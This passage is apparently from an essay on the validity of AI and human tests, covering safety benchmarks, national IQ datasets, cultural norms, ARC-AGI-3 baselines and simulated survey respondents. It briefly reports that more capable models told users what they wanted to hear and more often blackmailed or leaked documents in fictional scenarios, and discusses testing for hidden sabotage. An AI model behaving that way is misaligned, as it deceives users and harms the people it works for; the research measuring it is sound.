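For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of two American college admissions tests correlate at about 0.82. ETHICS scores therefore correlated with general ability as strongly as scores on two mathematics exams correlate with each other. They suggest that ETHICS tests moral knowledge, while the bottom two benchmarks test *propensities*, what a model tends to do. The two can differ, since a model may know what honesty requires and still tend to deceive.

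Ren and colleagues counted the negative correlations as low, which makes sense for their purpose, because nobody can advertise a bigger model as safer when its score falls. But −0.67 is a fairly strong correlation. The more capable models of 2024 were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, and general ability predicted a good deal of the differences between models.

The scoring formula also mattered here. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it assigns 70% confidence to its answers. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy because it also rewards accuracy. Another, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, correlated with accuracy at 0.20. A developer could report a large improvement in "calibration" or almost none from the same answers, depending on the measure.

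Later studies have mostly used tests of behaviour and found a looser connection with ability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models working as agents turn to dangerous tools, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general quality. Wang and colleagues ran several agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. Models that knew more did better on ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak documents (−0.44).

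A benchmark can be independent of general ability and still be a poor measure of safety, and the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues ran gave conflicting results. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. On R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless, the worst result of all. Its AgentHarm score may not reflect good values, because the scoring ignores whether the model refused, so a model that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe.

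Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and R-Judge in their first seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation disappeared with 18 models.

Some of the disagreement arises because "safety" covers several different things. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks on 134 models and found three factors. One was strictness in refusing requests, with three benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests at one end and a benchmark that penalises refusing harmless ones at the other. A model could therefore improve on those three by refusing more of everything. TruthfulQA belonged to a factor almost unrelated to strictness. An average of all eight scores would depend on how many benchmarks of each kind the tester included.

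Desai and colleagues found that when developers release a new commercial model, the only measure of bias they publish is often its accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes. Results on BBQ track reasoning ability.

### Checking against behaviour elsewhere

Models may still have values to measure, in the modest sense of lasting tendencies to choose some things over others, and Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that they don't. *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), uses words like "personality" and "values" only for systematic patterns in a model's responses, without claiming that the model has an inner life. On this definition, to say that a model has a certain value is to predict that the pattern will appear again in other settings, and a tester can check that prediction.

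Some predictions of this kind have succeeded. After Wang and colleagues controlled for the models' knowledge, AgentHarm scores still correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of whether models answer forbidden questions when users try to trick them. The sample was 19 models from a handful of developers, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests concern harmful requests, so the result supports a claim about willingness to help with harm, not safety in general. Still, we would expect this result if models differ in a real and fairly stable tendency. People and AI judges also agreed in Contreras's study, which suggests that models have recognisable habits, even though the models describe those habits badly.

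*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes building such tests by varying the conditions. A tester might check whether a model stays truthful when the user is confident but wrong, is upset, or claims to be an expert. The paper offers no data, but the approach addresses a weakness of questionnaires, since a model can learn to write "I may be wrong" without becoming any less likely to state falsehoods.

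Looking inside a model may help too. In four open models, Didenko and colleagues found patterns of activity that went with choosing one side or the other. Adding one of these patterns reversed between half and all of the choices they tried it on, so the pattern can control the answer. They did not check whether it also changed answers to unrelated questions, as it might if it represented something like "pick option 2".

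To validate the heater scenario, a tester could write fifty office tasks in which a model has a reason to leave out an awkward fact, and record how often each of thirty models does so. People who did not know the results could then read samples of the same models' real work, with customers' permission, and count the awkward facts the models left out. If the models that hid more in the test also hid more at work, the test could fairly be called a test of honesty, at least for office work. Otherwise, a buyer could learn very little from a high honesty score.

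This check works only for behaviour frequent enough to measure. A model might leave out an inconvenient fact once in a hundred tasks, but sabotage its employer once in ten million, or never. No sample of ordinary work would show whether a test for sabotage had ranked thirty models correctly. The tester would have to validate the test on milder, more frequent misconduct, such as ignoring an instruction and hiding having done so, and then argue that the rare behaviour has the same causes.

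## Drawing conclusions about a different population

Using mild misconduct to predict sabotage means carrying a conclusion from one kind of behaviour to another. Testers take a similar risk when they develop a test on one population and use it on another. For Binet and Simon's "mental level of eight" to mean the same thing in Dakar as in Paris, several things would have to be true:

- *Fair sample.* The children who took the test in Dakar resemble the children that the conclusion is about.
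- *Same construct.* The ability exists in Dakar in roughly the form it has in Paris.
- *Equal measurement.* Equally able children have the same chance of each score in both cities (measurement invariance).
- *Equal prediction.* If someone uses the score to forecast school marks, the same score goes with the same marks in both cities.

Few claims need all of these. A headteacher in Dakar who wants to know which pupils will fall behind needs only a test that predicts this in Dakar, and can check the predictions a year later. Someone who claims that children in Dakar are less intelligent than children in Paris needs a fair sample, the same construct and equal measurement, none of which can be established by checking on the pupils a year later.

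### IQ scores for whole countries

In *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002), the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen gave an average IQ for each of 185 countries. They had test results for only 81 and estimated the other 104 from neighbouring or comparable countries. They argued that differences in average intelligence, which they believed to be partly genetic, were a major cause of the gap between rich and poor countries.

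To combine tests from different places and decades, they set the British average at 100 and adjusted for the general rise in scores, by 2 points a decade for Raven's matrices and 3 for the Wechsler tests. They gave an IQ of 64 to any sample whose average fell below the first percentile of the British norms. If a country had several studies, they counted each equally, however many people had taken part.

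Their figure for Colombia began with 50 white boys at public schools in Medellín, whose results they converted to an IQ of 95. For the 75% of Colombians of Native American or mixed ancestry they used a figure of 89 from Peru, and for the 5% who were black they used a figure of 72 from Jamaica:

0.20 × 95 + 0.75 × 89 + 0.05 × 72 = 89

The 50 boys are the only Colombians in the result, although it looks like a measurement of Colombia. The figure for Ethiopia comes from 250 fifteen-year-olds who had emigrated to Israel.

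For Equatorial Guinea, Lynn and Vanhanen reported that 48 children aged 10 to 14 had an average IQ of 63, which they lowered to 59 because the test's norms were old. Their appendix gives no other information about the children. Gonthier, citing earlier critics, says that 63 was the average at a school in Spain for handicapped and brain-damaged children. If so, the adjusted score of 59 is not evidence about the population of Equatorial Guinea.

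One absurd figure among 81 would hardly affect a correlation between IQ and income. A choice of samples that consistently favoured low scores would matter more. *A systematic literature review of the average IQ of sub-Saharan Africans* examined the published results for Africa, where Lynn had put the average below 70, and arrived at about 80. Lynn and his colleague Gerhard Meisenberg replied that many of the review's samples came from elites and did not represent ordinary Africans. They accepted 26 of its 44 samples, added two of their own, and got an average of 69.

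The objection was reasonable in principle, since pupils at a fee-paying school poorly represent a country where many children get no schooling. So in *The dangers of unsystematic selection methods and the representativeness of 46 samples*, Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas (2010) checked how Lynn and Meisenberg had chosen their samples. Two doctoral students, who did not know the average scores, rated 46 samples on five criteria, such as whether the researchers had drawn the sample at random and whether the test-takers were healthy. These ratings hardly predicted which samples Lynn and Meisenberg had accepted, but the average IQ predicted it very well, with a correlation of −0.88. They had accepted every sample that averaged below 70 and none that averaged above 85.

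Some individual choices are hard to defend. Lynn and Meisenberg left out a fee-paying school in Nigeria with an average of 96 because it was an elite sample, but kept two other samples from fee-paying schools, which averaged 59 and 72. They also kept a group of Sudanese children who were not used to pencils and averaged 50 on the Draw-a-Man test but 94 on a test that needed no pencil, much like the Zambian children who copied patterns better in wire. Wicherts and colleagues found 109 African samples, with 37,811 people and an average of 76.5. A researcher would have to discard two-thirds of those people to bring the average down to 69 by dropping high-scoring samples.

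Defenders of national IQs also point out that the figures agree with other measures, such as income and school mathematics results. This is evidence that the figures are not just noise, but schooling could raise both IQ and mathematics scores. Lynn and Vanhanen described a Swedish study in which pupils who stayed at school until 18 gained about 10 IQ points over those who left at 13. They doubted that schooling had made these pupils more intelligent, because it might only have given them practice at the kinds of problems found in tests. If so, people with little schooling may get low scores because they lack that practice. According to the book, only 60% of children in the least developed countries went to primary school in the late 1990s.

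The higher average of about 80 doesn't measure African intelligence either. Wicherts and colleagues addressed the sampling problem, but a better sample doesn't make a test measure different groups equally well, and they had also found that Raven's matrices work less well in African samples than in Western ones.

Researchers still use the figures. According to Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database*, the psychologist Rebecca Sear has listed 174 studies that rely on them. By late 2025 she had written to 18 journals, and two had retracted a paper. Lynn's colleague David Becker has revised the database and dealt with some of its problems, but Wicherts thinks it still has many of the old flaws and that researchers should not use it until someone has validated it.

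### Whose norms and whose facts

AI researchers also generalize from particular groups of people when they compare models with "humans". In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues found that models of the time answered psychological questions most like people in rich Western countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the models' answers resembled those of its people.

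A much larger comparison, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), appeared in September 2026. It used ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies of how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours, such as kissing, talking and reading a newspaper, were in ten situations each. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google predicted the average ratings in each society. The differences they predicted between societies were, on average, less than half as large as the real ones. The models were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter. For each behaviour in each situation, their predictions correlated with the real ratings across societies at an average of 0.23 to 0.33.

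The models did better on kissing and flirting, possibly because people write more openly about how cultures differ on these. Asking in the local language helped a little. But Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and no model reproduced the difference in either Arabic or English.

Eriksson and colleagues also had the models rate the behaviours without naming a society. For three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the ones the same model had predicted for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. When the researchers instead ranked all 90 societies by how close their real answers were to the model's ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. It is therefore not quite accurate to call the models' norms American, because their default ratings were closer to their own predictions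 for the United States than to Americans' real answers.

The human data in this comparison have a similar weakness, because most of the 25,000 people were university students. In the 54 societies with enough students to check, the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full sample, but this is not very reassuring because students made up most of that sample.

Even a perfectly accurate national average would not be enough to predict what one person wants. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave people from five countries situations in which a local custom conflicted with a personal preference. A guest in India, for example, might want to start eating while the food is hot instead of waiting for the host. People agreed with one another least about their own countries. The models, most of them small, could match the majority's choice but predicted poorly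 how divided people were, and their best correlation with the human spread of answers was 0.24.

When we test whether a model knows how far a norm extends, the errors we find can depend on how we ask the question. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,323 norms and labelled some universal and others specific to one of 49 countries. When 21 models had to choose between the two labels, they typically erred by calling a universal norm local, and GPT-4.1 did this 70% of the time. This mistake almost disappeared when the models instead answered yes or no for one country at a time, but they then tended to attribute country-specific norms to other countries, in up to a third of cases.

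Some of those may not be mistakes. Liang and colleagues label the norm against sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice as Chinese. Japanese diners also object to upright chopsticks, so a model that said yes for Japan would be marked wrong for a correct answer.

Tests of factual knowledge also depend on who wrote the questions. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung, 2026) examined SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. It has 128 questions about Colombia, a large number for a country that Western tests often neglect, but 117 of them are about when a particular town was founded, and all 117 trace back to one contributor. A model could gain 2.7 percentage points by memorising these dates, which cover very little about Colombia.

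Zahra and colleagues also describe Global MMLU, an earlier audit of a widely used set of exam questions that developers had translated into many languages. It found that 28% of the questions needed culturally sensitive knowledge, and 84.9% of those about geography concerned North America or Europe. Translating a question does not remove the cultural knowledge needed to answer it. The ranking of models changed when the auditors looked only at the culturally sensitive questions.

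Zahra and colleagues' complaint that every SimpleQA question requires checking in English-language sources is less convincing. They gave each question 1 out of 2 on this point, which by their own definitions means that alternatives to English exist. For example, someone could presumably use Spanish sources to check when a Colombian town was founded.

### Human level in San Francisco

ARC-AGI-3, the set of video games without instructions, has one of the more careful human comparisons in AI testing. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that 458 people took part, while *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for such games, says 486. They were members of the public with varied jobs, ages and education, who played at a test centre in San Francisco. Each received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. By contrast, the human scores for another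 set of games described in *VISTA* come from two graduate students in computer science.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people out of a panel of about ten solved each one. On the 25 public games, people made 342 attempts and succeeded in 145, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved another. The makers also revised or removed games that were too hard for people, which is a little like Binet keeping the tasks that sorted Parisian children by age.

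A low success rate doesn't show that the players who failed were unable to solve the games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people tried about nine games per session, and a few rushed through with little effort. Players also earned $5 per solution, which gave them a reason to drop a hard game and try the next.

The standard for efficiency is the median among people who finished the level, so it excludes those who didn't. A score of 100% therefore means playing every level about as efficiently as the typical person who finished it, which is considerably better than the typical participant did. GPT-6 Astra reached that score, so it did better than "human level" suggests.

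The human baseline also depends on where the players came from. Suppose the median player in San Francisco finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 20, so the model scores (10/20)² = 25%. If players in another city, with less experience of video games, needed 15 actions, the same run would score (15/20)² = 56%. Nobody knows how large these differences are, but ARC Prize has published its recordings, so researchers elsewhere could repeat the study on the public games.

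### From people to machines

All these comparisons at least use people as the standard for people, or for a game that people can play. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that psychological tests lose their meaning altogether when researchers give them to AI models. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but if the number were zero, nobody would conclude that the robot had died. Their argument goes roughly like this:

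1. A psychological test is more than a list of questions. Its makers choose the questions, and work out what the scores mean, by studying how a particular human population answers.
2. AI models do not belong to that population, so the questions may relate to one another, and to behaviour, differently in models.
3. The trait itself may not exist in models in its human form, because human traits developed in creatures with bodies and social lives.
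4. Comparing two populations on a trait requires equal measurement.
5. Researchers often compare people with models without checking for it. On personality questionnaires, models' answers have not shown the human pattern.
6. Researchers therefore cannot treat a model's score as a measurement of the human trait.

They add that the usual comparisons are too easy to pass. In one sample, people's average scores for the main personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. If half the questions are reverse-scored, a model that answers 5 to everything averages 3, so it would look like a typical person even though its answers don't depend on the questions.

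The argument seems sound, but it shows only that a score from a human test means little for a model without further evidence. It doesn't establish Sühr and colleagues' conclusion that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and write new ones, because a test can work on things its makers never tried it on. A kitchen scale checked only with flour will also weigh sugar, because we know that it responds only to weight. We don't know that an intelligence test responds only to intelligence, so researchers have to check whether it works on a model, and they may find that it does.

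New tests also need to be checked against behaviour. The questionnaire that Contreras wrote for AI models predicted their behaviour about as poorly as the human questionnaires that Jung and colleagues tried, so this checking seems to matter more than whether a test was designed for humans or for AI.

Many AI tests also avoid the problem because they have a direct criterion of success. A program can be run against its checks, and a computer can verify a proof. Interpreting such results requires no human norm group or theory of intelligence unless people use them to infer something else. For example, someone who passes a law exam can normally also remember a client's name the next day. Examiners don't test this because nearly all candidates can do it, but a model that loses its notes between conversations may be unable to.

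A test whose questions have right answers can still weight its subjects arbitrarily. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, the set of exam questions behind Global MMLU, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose one model gets 80% in law and 40% in chemistry, and another gets 70% and 90%. Over all these questions, the first model scores higher, 74% to 73%. That weighting might suit a law firm, but nothing about general intelligence makes law almost six times as important as chemistry.

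Another paper called *Position*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), objects to the narrower practice of using tests from cognitive psychology to find out whether a language model represents concepts as people do. It argues that these tests come mostly from narrow Western groups, that culture affects how people think as well as what they think about, and that researchers should not expect a model trained on text from all over the world to match one group. It also argues that models' answers change with small changes in the prompt, whereas the tests were built to measure stable mental structures.

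The point about Western samples is a good one. If a test of concepts rewarded grouping foods with foods, a model that put the potato with the knife would lose marks for answering as many Kpelle adults did. Researchers could fix this with better sampling, for example by collecting answers in thirty countries and checking which, if any, the model's answers resemble. But the objection from Sühr and colleagues would apply even if every person on earth had taken the test.

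The rest of the ICML argument is weaker. Models' default answers closely matched their own portrayal of the United States, which suggests that training on text from many countries hasn't given them an evenly global outlook. People's answers can also change with the wording of a question. The Kpelle adults produced completely different groups when a researcher asked how a fool would do it. Models' answers may well be less stable than people's, but researchers would have to vary the wording for both to show this.

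### From machines back to people

Some researchers and companies now make the reverse inference. They have a language model fill in a questionnaire as a woman of 34 who manages a shop, then as a man of 50 who works in a bank, and so on. They use the results to try out questions or plan a study, and sometimes in place of a survey of real people.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested this with a survey that asked 263 Lithuanian employees about change at work, their engagement and their performance. They gave 37 models the profiles of real respondents and had the models answer the same 68 questions. The models usually got the direction of relationships right. For example, changing a profile's job level or education moved the answers in the same direction as in the human data, and by about the same amount.

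But each simulated employee's answers were too uniform. A real person's answers typically varied by 1.19 points around their own average, and a simulated person's by 0.79. The simulated answers also showed effects that the real ones didn't. Researchers often look for chains of influence, in which one attitude changes another, and that changes performance. The team checked seven chains for which the human data gave no good evidence, and four of them looked statistically solid in the models' answers. The team also used simulated employees to build a formula for predicting real ones, but the formula did worse than guessing the average for everybody.

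A statistical formula that used no language model did about as well as the best language model, scoring 0.82 to the model's 0.81 on an overall index of similarity to the human data. The formula copied the spread of answers to each question, and the correlations between questions, from other employees' answers.

The team's October 2026 follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 47 ordinary language models, including 11 recent ones, and found no sign that newer models were better. In 5 of 10 product lines, the newest model did worse than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and it did not do better by that much in any line. The study also tested 14 "decision models", which give a probability for each point on the scale instead of writing an answer. Their probabilities, averaged over many people, came closer to the real spread of answers to each question, but most ordinary models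 were better at reproducing how answers to different questions were correlated.

The follow-up also corrected the original audit in the models' favor. The audit had compared the models with the real answers of the same 100 people whose profiles they used, and those answers scored 0.89. But these people were among the 263 who served as the standard, which gave them an unfair advantage. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė took a different 100 people and removed the overlap, the people scored below the best models. So with samples of this size, the index cannot show whether a model is worse than a fresh group of humans. The models' uniform answers and invented effects are better reasons for caution.

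Part of the problem was that the profiles contained too little information for any model to predict answers well. A formula that used the same information about each employee, such as age, sector and position, predicted individual answers only 1.0% better than ignoring that information did. The profiles also didn't mention that the survey took place in March and April 2020, during Lithuania's first lockdown. In a study that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite, researchers instead used interviews to build simulated versions of 1,052 Americans. The simulations matched people's answers almost as well as the people matched their own when asked again.

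So it is probably reasonable to use a model to check whether a question is confusing, or which way an effect is likely to go. Researchers are most tempted to replace people with models when a group is expensive to reach, such as farmers in a remote region, but they are also least likely to have real answers from those groups to check the model against. If models shrink the differences between such people and everyone else, as they did with everyday norms, a researcher could conclude from a simulated survey that the farmers want much the same things as people in the capital.

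### What a population of models is

A hundred simulated employees from one model are in an important sense one respondent who has answered a hundred times. Studies of many models raise a similar doubt. Equal measurement is a property of populations, so to check it between people and AI, researchers need a sample of each. They know roughly what a sample of people is, but a sample of AI models is harder to define. One public leaderboard has listed more than 4,500 models, but some are near-copies of others, and even unrelated companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may not count as independent respondents.

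Statisticians have a formula for samples that consist of clusters of similar members. If n models form families of m models each, and the scores of two models in the same family correlate at ρ, the sample is worth about as much for estimating an average as

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent models. With 100 models in five families of 20 and a correlation of 0.8, this is 100 / 16.2, or about 6. A researcher who treated them as 100 separate cases would be far too confident.

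The formula assumes that the families are independent, which is doubtful. The four models that predicted everyday norms came from three companies, yet they largely did well and badly on the same behaviours, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.90. A fifth model from a fourth company might have added little new information.

Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the same Francis Galton who tested people's sight and hearing. In 1889 he objected to a study that compared customs across hundreds of societies, because some societies might have inherited a custom from a common ancestor or copied it from a neighbour. Anthropologists now often choose one society from each region. AI researchers could likewise choose one model from each family, though this might leave them with only a dozen models.

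Which population matters depends on the question. A hospital choosing between four models can test all four on its own records and does not need to generalise to any others. Someone who wants to know how AI affects the public should give most weight to the few models that most people use. Odd models that nobody would buy are more useful for separating reasoning from knowledge. A government that wants to predict how next year's models will behave has no sample of them, but it could test how well such predictions work by using only models from before 2026 to forecast the results of those released since.
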